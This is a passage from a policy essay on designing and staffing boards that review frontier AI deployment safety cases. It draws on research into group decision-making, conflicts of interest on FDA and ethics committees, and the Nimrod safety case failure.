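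Review boards are prone to hidden profiles because every member reads the company's summary, while each specialist's concerns come from her own field. Suppose all three members of a board have read two reassuring test results, and each also knows of a different concern. Each counts two points for release and one against, so all three vote to approve. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have counted two for and three against. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the same example, but about whether a suspect is guilty. Real reasons differ in weight, and a single serious concern can be enough to stop a release.

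A well-run board is probably less likely than the students in these experiments to overlook information that only one member has. Stasser and Titus collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory, while reviewers can keep their papers and adjourn to check something. Reviewers also know which colleague is the biologist and can ask her.

A chair can do a lot to improve a board's decision by asking each member what she knows that the others don't. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about the facts they shared, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. It may also help if members know each other. In a detective exercise in *Group composition and decision making*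 (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale), groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when each member had different ones. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the others pooled their information. The members of a joint board drawn from several organisations will start out as strangers, so it would make sense for them to practise on an old safety case first.

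### Groups are good at judging arguments

Discussion looks much better in other experiments. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if one side has a vowel, the other has an even number". Many people pick the vowel and the even number. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule.

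In Moshman and Geil (1998), 70% to 80% of students solved this task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller but still large gain, from 9% to 50%. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues) found that most people, including specialists, underestimate how much discussion helps, so a company that designs a board by intuition may allow too little time for discussion.

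Trouche and colleagues also tested whether people respond to an argument itself or to the confidence of the person making it. They gave 42 students three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and students had to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents comes to mind first. Each student then read one printed argument that an earlier participant had given, with nothing to show how confident that person had been. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched 45% of the time, and no student with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

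A confident person can still persuade others of a wrong answer in a live discussion. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident person was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who alone had the right answer but were not very sure of it tended to keep quiet. In later experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the person with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. The results may differ partly because Trouche and colleagues counted only people who could justify their answer, while people who guess correctly on a multiple-choice question have no argument to offer.

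The 45% figure gives a rough idea of what discussion could do for a board. In the five-member example, each member notices a serious flaw 30% of the time, and three must object to stop the release. If anyone who notices the flaw explains it, and each of the other members then has a 45% chance of being persuaded, the board stops the release 64% of the time instead of 16%, which is much better than a single reviewer. If a member who is alone in noticing the flaw says nothing, the figure falls to 42%. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a flaw in a safety case is as easy to explain as the bat-and-ball puzzle, but it does show how much less likely a board is to stop a flawed release when people keep lone doubts to themselves.

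### When each result applies to a deployment justification

Some flaws in a safety case are like the puzzles in that anyone shown the evidence can confirm them. For example, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Another example is a source that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. If one member points out such a flaw, a competent board should usually come to agree with her.

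On other questions, no member can prove the answer to the rest. Examples include whether it is enough to monitor 10% of the sessions in which staff use a coding agent, and whether a model's good behaviour in artificial tests is much evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Stasser and Titus chose to study judgements like these, which no accepted system of logic can settle. Their results are the better guide when the argument against a release consists of several modest doubts held by different people, none of them alarming by itself.

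A deployment justification usually contains both kinds of question, so a board should separate them. It can settle the provable objections one at a time, then list the remaining doubts and judge them together. For example, a virologist may doubt that a biology test was hard enough, and a security engineer may doubt that the filter blocks every dangerous request. Either doubt may be tolerable if the other safeguard holds, but the board has to consider that both could fail.

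Discussion seems to improve a group's performance when members have common incentives but disagree about something, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. Board members with the same training may disagree too little, and a member whose employer profits from the release doesn't fully share the others' incentives.

### Writing doubts down before the meeting

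The simplest precaution is for members to write down their doubts privately before hearing anyone else's. The six outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case did this, and their initial lists of doubts were valuable.

Having members write down their views privately before a meeting isn't enough by itself. The students in the 1985 experiment privately recorded a preference and listed everything they could remember about the candidates before they talked. But the groups did not work from those lists, and most groups with divided information still chose the wrong candidate. A chair should therefore circulate members' doubts before the meeting but withhold their verdicts. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that came next and made worse decisions.

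The Delphi method is a more formal version in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise their own. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models as the experts to estimate how likely each claim in a safety case is to be true. The paper gives reproducibility as an advantage, since human opinions are hard to reproduce. That helps an outside checker, but a board shouldn't substitute agreement among models for its own judgement, because the models may share a blind spot.

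### Appointed challengers and sincere dissenters

A board can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against release. Schwenk (1990) combined the results of experiments on devil's advocates and found that groups with one made better decisions than groups that received only an expert's recommendation. That comparison resembles a board's situation, because a deployment justification is a recommendation from the company's own experts.

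Appointed critics may help with hidden profiles too. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more information, both shared and unshared, than groups that talked freely. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups in free discussion. But they also had more personal conflict, which would matter for a board that has to meet again over the next model. The benefit may also shrink when the best option is harder to see, according to the study.

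Sincere dissenters seem to be even more useful than people assigned to argue the other side. In Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), groups with a sincere dissenter thought of more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of a devil's advocate. One plausible reason is that colleagues can dismiss an assigned critic's objections as part of the job. The experiment measured the ideas people produced, so it doesn't show whether sincere dissent also helps a group find flaws in a technical document.

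For frontier AI, Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend a "dialectical method", in which challengers from inside and outside the company explicitly aim to find flaws in the safety case. They argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They also suggest choosing which objections to investigate first by considering how likely each one is to hold up, how much it would weaken the safety case, and how much work it would take to resolve. A board with 40 objections to review and one week until launch would need a similar way to prioritize them.

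An outside challenger may sincerely believe that the system is unsafe, so the method does not depend on pretence. A board could make sincere doubt more likely by reading members' private lists first and giving the role to whoever has the most serious doubts. It should also give that person time to find an ally. In the student president experiment, all seven groups that chose A even though information was divided among their members began with at least two members who preferred him. But two supporters are half of a group of four, so those decisions may owe more to A's initial support than to persuasion.

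### Voting at the same time, and on the right question

If members vote aloud one after another, later voters can follow earlier ones. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Committee members used to vote in sequence, but in the late 2000s the agency switched to simultaneous voting, after which members state their votes and reasons for the record. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, the economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord studied votes under both systems and found evidence that members voting in sequence sometimes followed earlier votes against their own assessment.

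This was not a controlled experiment, since the drugs differed from year to year and the agency tightened its rules on members' financial ties at around the same time. But simultaneous voting takes almost no extra effort, and members still have to defend their votes if they are asked for reasons afterwards. Simultaneous voting can't undo any influence from the discussion, which is another reason to record doubts beforehand.

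A board must also decide what to vote on. Suppose a safety case has two steps, both of which must hold. One member accepts both steps, a second rejects only the first, and a third rejects only the second. If the board votes on each step separately, both pass two to one, but if it votes on the case as a whole, the case fails two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A company that controls the agenda could exploit it by asking for a vote on each step.

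Small doubts about the components of a safety case can also add up to a large doubt about its overall claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. If a board accepted each component at 95% confidence, its confidence in the overall claim would be only about 70%, assuming the components are independent. Members should therefore vote on the overall claim and record which components they doubt.

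### Two committees often disagree

Even a careful vote may depend on who is on the board. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some of its submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23%) in 2021. Committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years, roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

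Deployment boards might be more consistent than NeurIPS committees. NeurIPS committees choose the best papers for a limited number of places, so small differences of opinion can change the result, while a deployment board compares each model with a safety standard. But researchers agree more about what makes a good machine learning paper than about what makes a good safety case. The experiments also didn't include single reviewers, who may well disagree with each other even more than committees do.

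If boards are inconsistent, companies can benefit from resubmitting rejected cases. When a borderline case has a 50% chance of approval from each board, a company that can take it unchanged to a second, newly chosen board has a 75% chance of approval from at least one of them. A board should therefore accept a resubmission only with new evidence or a changed system, and the next reviewers should see the earlier objections. Occasionally having two boards judge the same case independently would show how much the verdict depends on the members.

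### The case for one accountable person

All this procedure takes time, and there is a good argument for giving the decision to one person, who can make it in an afternoon. Everyone knows whom to question if the model does harm, which gives her a strong reason to read the evidence carefully. A board member who approves a bad release can say that the vote was eight to one, that biology wasn't her field, or that she assumed someone else had checked. One person also has to reach a consistent view, while a majority can agree on a release for reasons that contradict each other.

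People feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The effect is probably smaller for reviewers because they have an assigned duty and time to think, but they face the same temptation to leave a difficult check to someone else.

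On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. BAE Systems had written the safety case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence had accepted it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

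Each of the three organisations relied on the others and none properly checked the argument, though together they appeared to provide three layers of checking. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but let the other two believe it had finished the job. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. The project team was reassured by both companies, and many of the people involved assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

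The Nimrod case only partly supports the argument for one accountable person, because the aircraft already had one. The leader of the project team was formally responsible for its airworthiness. He delegated the safety case to a relatively junior manager and did not supervise the work adequately, and giving him sole authority would not have made him read the safety case. After the review, the Ministry of Defence gave named "duty holders" personal responsibility for the safety of flying. It also set up an independent regulator, so it did not treat personal responsibility as a substitute for outside checking.

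A company can combine the two by having a board advise while one named person decides. The board looks for flaws and sends the decision-maker its objections, including those that only one member holds. The decision-maker answers each objection in writing and signs the decision. To guard against what happened with the Nimrod, each board member should sign for the parts of the safety case they personally checked, so that readers can see which parts nobody has signed for.

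Insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic already take advice and then decide, but neither company has to answer an outside board's objections before a release. Requiring them to answer would keep responsibility clear, and the delay could be short if the board had a fixed deadline.

The person who decides may be the one who most wants to launch, and she can ignore good advice. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also note that executives may have limited technical background, and recommend showing them visually how confident they should be in a safety case. A diagram may help, but it could also make a specialist's serious objection look minor, so the decision-maker should hear that objection directly from the specialist. She should be able to take urgent steps that reduce risk, such as withdrawing a model that is causing harm, and explain them to the board afterwards.

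## How conflicts of interest change reviewers' decisions

The calculations so far assume that every board member only wants the right answer. But most people who know enough to review a frontier model have a stake in the result. One may own shares in the company, another may want its next contract, and a third may have spent ten years publicly warning that AI will end in catastrophe. Interests like these can change even a completely honest reviewer's vote.

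### The ties an AI reviewer may have

Employment is the most obvious conflict of interest, because an employee who blocks a launch may have to keep working for the people who wanted it. A former employee who kept her shares also has a conflict, because she still gains if the launch goes well.

A contract or job that a reviewer hopes to get gives a company more influence over her than fees it has already paid, because she can still lose the future work. CNA reports that experts have questioned the independence of outside AI evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may reasonably wonder whether the company will invite her back.

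A tie can also involve no money. METR accepts no funding from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, so it can probably risk displeasing any one company. But it needs the companies' models much more than their money, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta provide it with access to their models and with tokens, the units in which developers meter model use.

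Friendship and shared history are hard to avoid in a field this small. METR, one of OpenAI's four assessors, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who now sits on the committee that oversees OpenAI's releases. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. This is not evidence that METR goes easy on its former colleagues, and it has published plenty of criticism of AI companies' arguments. But a rule against shares and fees would leave some ties in place. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the independence Anthropic asks of evaluators as owning no part of the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

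An engineer reviewing a rival company's model has a reason to delay its release, because her employer would benefit. She also has a reason to be lenient. If she helps reject a safety case because its tests are weak, the board may apply the same standard to her own company's next model.

The last tie is a public commitment to a view on AI risk. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article about bias on medical panels, cites a report which concluded that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory are likely to resist evidence that their field has found nothing. Similarly, reviewers would find it embarrassing to approve a frontier model after publicly saying that such models are out of control, or to object to one after mocking those fears. Critics raise this concern about METR. Some of its funders have links to effective altruism, a movement in which many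 people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also questioned METR's connections to people and investors associated with Anthropic.

Board members who represent the public may also have ties to industry. Committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to these members' links with advocacy groups that drug companies fund. A board that reserves a seat for civil society should therefore ask who funds the member's organisation.

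### How a tie works on an honest reviewer

Suppose a safety case reports a low score on a test of hacking ability, with a footnote saying that the testers stopped early. A reviewer who wants the model to pass looks for a reason why stopping early doesn't matter, finds a plausible one and moves on, while a reviewer who wants it to fail asks for the records and searches them until something looks wrong. Each stops looking once the evidence supports the answer they prefer, though neither has lied or ignored the footnote.

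Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether this happens to professionals. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which a company proposed a questionable way of presenting its accounts and accounting rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in the company. Auditors working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, and those working for the investor approved 21%.

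The gap was modest, but the conflict of interest that caused it was also weak. The auditors only read that they worked for one side or the other, and no client was going to pay them or complain. They also had good reasons to guard against bias. The title of their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. The gap was statistically significant (p = .037), but a related difference in how favourably the auditors valued the items in the accounts was not.

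Half the auditors had to work out the right accounting for themselves before they judged the company's version, but this order made no significant difference to their bias. A board may therefore still get biased views from conflicted members even if it asks them to write down their own views before reading the company's argument.

Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments, each with 112 members of the public, to examine what people privately believed. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated over an invented company, each advised by an agent. Afterwards the agents privately gave the researchers their estimates of the company's value, and earned extra money if they came close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

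The agents now had good reason to estimate the value impartially, but they could not set aside the side they had represented. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role might have affected their estimates but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

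These private estimates did not differ significantly between agents who received a flat fee, agents who earned more if their client did well, and agents who could receive future business from the client. In the last experiment, they also did not differ significantly between agents who had chatted with their client and agents who had never met them. But each experiment had only 56 agents, split across several conditions, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. A few minutes of conversation also creates a much weaker bond than a ten-year friendship. The results therefore show that taking a side can bias estimates even without money or friendship, but they don't show that money and friendship are harmless.

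The prospect of future work changed what agents told their clients. Only 17% of agents who might receive future business simply endorsed the client's valuation, compared with about half of the others. But two thirds of the changes these agents suggested moved the valuation further in the client's favour. A review board could mistake an evaluator's criticism for proof of independence, when some criticism only helps the company make its case more persuasive.

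*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without noticing. If the paper is right, asking a board member whether her shares will affect her judgement is nearly useless, because she may sincerely answer no and be wrong.

The auditors are the best available comparison for an AI review board because they were experienced professionals judging whether someone else's document met a vague standard. The experiment also provides evidence of cause and effect, since the only planned difference between the two groups was who had supposedly hired them. It doesn't show how large the effect would be with real money, real colleagues and months of contact, or whether the auditors would have behaved the same way if their names had appeared on a public report.

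### Two conflicted members out of five

Small biases matter more when the whole board shares them. Suppose five members each reject a flawed safety case as often as the auditors rejected the accounts. If they work for an outsider, each votes to stop the deployment 79% of the time, and a majority wrongly approves it 7% of the time. If they all work for the company, each votes to stop it 71% of the time, and wrongful approvals rise to 15%. By hiring the whole board itself, a company might therefore shift each member's rejection rate by only eight percentage points but more than double the board's wrongful approvals, without bribing or pressuring anyone.

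A stronger conflict in only some of the members can do more damage. If five impartial members discuss a flawed deployment and each then votes to stop it with probability 0.7, a majority stops it 84% of the time. If two of the five instead always approve, the other three must all vote to stop it, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The board now lets through about two thirds of such deployments, even though the conflicted members are a minority and have persuaded nobody.

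The result is very different if any one member can force the company to answer an objection in writing before release. The chance that at least one of five impartial members does so is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. If two of the five never object, the chance is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%.

| Board | A majority stops the flawed deployment | At least one member forces a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five impartial members | 84% | 99.8% |
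| One always approves | 65% | 99.2% |
| Two always approve | 34% | 97.3% |
| Two are mildly biased and object half the time | 72% | 99.3% |

How much a conflict matters therefore depends largely on the voting rule. Under majority rule, a conflicted member holds a vote that the others need, while under the other rule the most she can do is withhold her own objection. However, the two columns measure different things, because a company that has to answer an objection can answer it badly and still release the model if whoever makes the final decision accepts the answer.

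The protection is also weaker for flaws that are hard to see. If each impartial member objects only 30% of the time, as reviewers did with the planted errors in medical papers, the chance that an objection forces an answer falls from 83% to 66% when two of the five members always approve, and the chance that a majority stops the deployment falls from 16% to 3%.

A member who always objects creates the opposite problem. Suppose a rival's engineer objects to everything, and the other four members each wrongly object to 5% of sound cases. Under majority rule, the board still refuses only 1.4% of sound cases, but if any one member can stop a release, she stops all of them. Giving members a right to demand written answers instead of a veto avoids this, though the company would still want to limit how many answers a hostile member can demand.

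### Votes on US drug committees

The FDA's advisory committees resemble a review board more closely than any laboratory experiment does. Their members question a company's evidence before they vote, and the agency publishes transcripts that include the members' disclosed ties. The committees' votes advise the FDA, which makes the decision.

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) reviewed the records of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. The agency seldom excluded them, and only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal, meaning the member stayed out of the meeting.

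For 76 meetings about specific drugs, the researchers could compare members' conflicts of interest with a yes-or-no vote. When they recounted each vote without the conflicted members, no result switched between favourable and unfavourable. The FDA's supporters took this as proof that its conflict rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. The finding is more believable because the researchers had little reason to want it. They worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure.

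Recounting the votes without conflicted members made the result less favourable to the drug in 31 meetings and more favourable in 8. Much of this difference probably comes from counting fewer votes rather than from bias. If a committee backs a drug by 12 votes to 0 and three conflicted members are excluded, the margin drops from 12 to 9 even though those three voted like everybody else. The recount included unanimous votes of this kind.

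Comparing members of the same committee is more informative. Those with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as those without one, so if 60% of members without a conflict voted yes, about 66% of those with one would have. This figure is about individual members' votes, but the paper at one point describes it as a 10% greater likelihood that the *meeting* would favour the drug, and RAPS's *Conflicts of interest on FDA's advisory committees* repeated that description. The difference matters because the recount shows that individual votes had little effect on the outcomes.

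The link was clearest for members with ties to a competitor, who were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug. Members with ties to the drug's maker showed no significant difference, though only 11 meetings were usable. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the people with the strongest ties to the maker, or that any tie may be a sign of sympathy with the whole industry. If the second explanation is right, giving a rival's engineer a seat on an AI board might add another member sympathetic to the industry rather than the hostile critic one might expect.

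A 2005 meeting outside the study went differently. A committee considered whether three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors should stay on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. The case is notorious and so a poor guide to the average meeting, but it shows that conflicted votes can decide a result when the other members are evenly split.

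*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. That was enough to separate members by the kind of tie they had. The results are odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, and each ratio divides the odds for members with a given kind of tie by the odds for members with no ties. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if untied members voted yes 60% of the time.

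| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Both the drug's sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| The sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Served on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

An exclusive tie therefore seems more worrying than several ties with competing interests, because a consultant who works for the whole industry has less to fear from offending one client. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that screening members by the number of ties alone would exclude good members along with bad ones.

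AI companies discussed banning evaluators from working inside two of them at once. This ban would tie each evaluator to a single company, and on the drug committees, ties to a single company were associated with biased votes.

These findings are all correlational. A company naturally invites doctors who already like its drug onto its advisory board, and they would probably have voted for it without the invitation, which may explain much of the very high figure for advisory boards. The lack of a significant effect among members with several ties also does not prove that there is none. An AI company could equally choose evaluators who already think well of it. Whether the company bought a favourable opinion or selected one hardly matters for a board's purposes, because the member is more likely to approve in either case.

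The size of the effect may not carry over to AI review boards. The drug committees had a median of 9 members and 4 voting consultants, and 34 of the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues studied were unanimous, so one or two biased votes seldom changed the outcome. On a board of five, they would change it more often. Drug reviewers also work to firmer standards than AI reviewers do, which leaves them less room for wishful interpretation.

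### Ethics boards and the invented medical device

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most research on human subjects before it starts. On paper, these boards are close to the multi-party ideal. Federal rules require at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and bar members from reviewing any project in which they have a conflict of interest.

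Review board members do not always abstain when they have a conflict of interest. *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (Campbell et al., 2006) reports a survey of members at 100 academic institutions, 36% of whom had at least one tie to industry in the previous year. Of the 62 voting members who had seen a proposal from a company they had ties with, or from one of its competitors, about a third voted on such proposals at least occasionally, and 19% always did.

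When the team repeated the survey in 2014, 80% of members with conflicts reported them to the board, up from 55%, and 68% always left the room during the discussion, up from 38%, according to Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015). A quarter still voted, and the fall since the first survey was too small to be statistically significant. Almost a third of all members didn't know whether their board had a policy on conflicts.

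The surveys are much weaker evidence on whether ties changed any decisions. In the first one, 85.5% of members said they had never thought a colleague's industry ties affected a decision improperly. But members may have missed such bias, since the experiments with agents suggest that people struggle to see it even in themselves. According to Imaging Technology News, Campbell acknowledged that finding out would take a different method, such as tracing problem cases back to see whether a relationship had played a part.

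In 2014, 14% of members also reported having seen a proposal presented with a bias against industry, compared with 8% who had seen one presented with a bias in its favour. These are only impressions, and a member with industry ties may see hostility where others see rigour. Still, a board needs to guard against bias in both directions.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the boards more directly by trying to fool them. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device for healing after surgery that matched several of the FDA's own examples of "significant risk" products. They sent the proposal to three independent boards, meaning private boards outside the organisations whose research they reviewed.

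Two of the boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer, and a member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for minor edits, described the device as "probably very safe" and approved the study 7 to 0. The proposal falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A quick search of the FDA's database would have shown this, but the board didn't look, and it took the claim as a reason not to assess the risk any further.

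The approving board was Coast IRB of Colorado, according to ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials*. Coast later said it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system. All seven members missed the false claim about FDA clearance.

GAO tested whether boards check what they are told, and its test can't isolate the effect of conflicts. It tried only three boards, chose ones with relatively light paperwork, and did not compare members who had ties against those who had none. Coast advertised the speed of its reviews, which is suggestive because a board that competes for customers has a reason to be quick and agreeable. But the two boards that rejected the study were also independent.

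GAO also set up a fake board with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real research company sent it a proposal for trials involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired, so there was at least some demand for easy reviewers. AI companies are in a similar position when they choose their own evaluators, though there are far fewer companies and evaluators, and the public watches them more closely. One lesson from GAO's investigation is easy to apply to AI, whatever the reviewers' motives. A board should verify a few of the company's factual claims itself, starting with any claim that would excuse the company from further tests.

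### What a board loses by excluding people with ties

Barring everyone with a conflict of interest would be the simplest response, but the strongest argument against it is that these people often know the most. When an FDA committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, it met without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. A board reviewing a frontier model could likewise lose its only member who has trained one.

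Some fields may have few experts without ties to industry. *Conflicts of interest for members of the US 2020 dietary guidelines* reports that 19 of the 20 members of the guidelines' advisory committee had some relationship with industry. Most of the ethics board members in Campbell's first survey thought colleagues with industry experience were useful when reviewing industry's proposals. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the FDA's rules let a member with a conflict take part if the agency's need for her services outweighed the conflict.

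This evidence is weaker than it looks. The figure for the dietary committee covers only the people chosen, so it doesn't show how many untied experts were available. Some of the ethics board members who gave their opinion had ties themselves, so they were vouching for their own usefulness. Lurie and colleagues found conflicts in 51% of appearances on one drug committee but only 10% on another. The figure was 20% or lower on seven of the 16 committees, so the FDA could find untied experts for many subjects when it tried. If removing the conflicted members would have changed none of the results, the committees didn't need their votes, though they may have needed their contributions to the discussion.

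None of these studies measured whether experts with ties find more flaws than experts without them, but we can calculate how good they would have to be to improve a board's decisions. In the earlier example, each impartial member votes to stop a flawed deployment 70% of the time. Three such members, deciding by majority, stop it 78% of the time. Adding two members with ties raises that rate if each would vote to stop the deployment more than about 60% of the time, and lowers it if each would do so less often. A somewhat biased expert can therefore still be worth giving a vote.

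Her knowledge can also help the board if she doesn't vote. If she explains the technical evidence well enough that the three impartial members each vote correctly 80% of the time, their majority stops the flawed deployment 90% of the time, which is more often than five impartial members did without her. But she could also mislead them by playing down her concerns, and members who know less than she does may not notice.

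The shortage of frontier AI experts without industry ties is probably real on some subjects and exaggerated on others. Hardly anyone outside the large developers has trained a model at frontier scale. But many outsiders can judge whether a survey was fair, whether a biology test was hard enough, or whether a cited source supports a claim, and most of the flaws that METR and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found were of this kind. A board could fill most of its seats with such people and bring in someone from the industry for questions that only an insider can answer.

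The board should also treat a shareholding reviewer's claims differently depending on whether they favor the company. If a former employee with shares objects that the company's monitoring has a gap, she is arguing against her own interest, and the other reviewers can check. If she says the gap is nothing to worry about, she may well be right, but the board should ask someone without shares to confirm it.

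## Rules for keeping reviewers independent

### Keeping people with ties out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes share ownership rules that depend on the reviewer's role, because barring everyone who owns shares in an AI company from reviewing it would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. The lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit, should own no shares directly in the company. Other members of the team may own some if they disclose them. Someone who left the company recently could answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but should not lead the audit.

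The paper leaves detailed rules for some awkward cases to later work. A former employee of a private company may be unable to sell her shares at short notice, and anyone with an index fund may own a small part of a firm that owns part of the developer. The paper also acknowledges that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing, might discourage this.

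Several employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. These organisations assess AI companies and would struggle to recruit under a total ban, so the employees have an interest in the milder rule. The rule is still sensible, because a shareholder can explain a technical point without judging the case.

An auditing firm can also depend too heavily on one client. Rules in other fields often treat this as a danger when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. To stay below 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients paying equal fees, but few companies build frontier models. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also have other kinds of client. They also want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, since a firm that earns little from audits may earn a lot from advice.

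Recusal from particular cases is a narrower remedy. It suits ties that affect only some cases, such as the one that keeps Paul Christiano out of OpenAI matters at the US government's testing centre, but it works badly when a tie affects every case. If a board reviews only one company, a member who owns shares in that company would have to miss every meeting. On a joint board, an engineer could recuse herself from her employer's cases, but her employer would still have a stake in all the others.

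Recusal can make a flawed deployment harder to stop. If two of five members recuse themselves and the rules still require three votes to stop a deployment, the remaining three must all agree, so each recusal has the same effect as a vote to approve. A board should base the required number of votes on the members present, or keep substitutes ready.

### Disclosure and the jars of coins

Disclosure is easier than either remedy and lets everyone keep their seat. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks AI evaluators to signal potential conflicts. AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial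 dependence. These rules come from the evaluators' own association, the AI Evaluator Forum, which recommends baseline standards for evaluators' contracts and whose founders include METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

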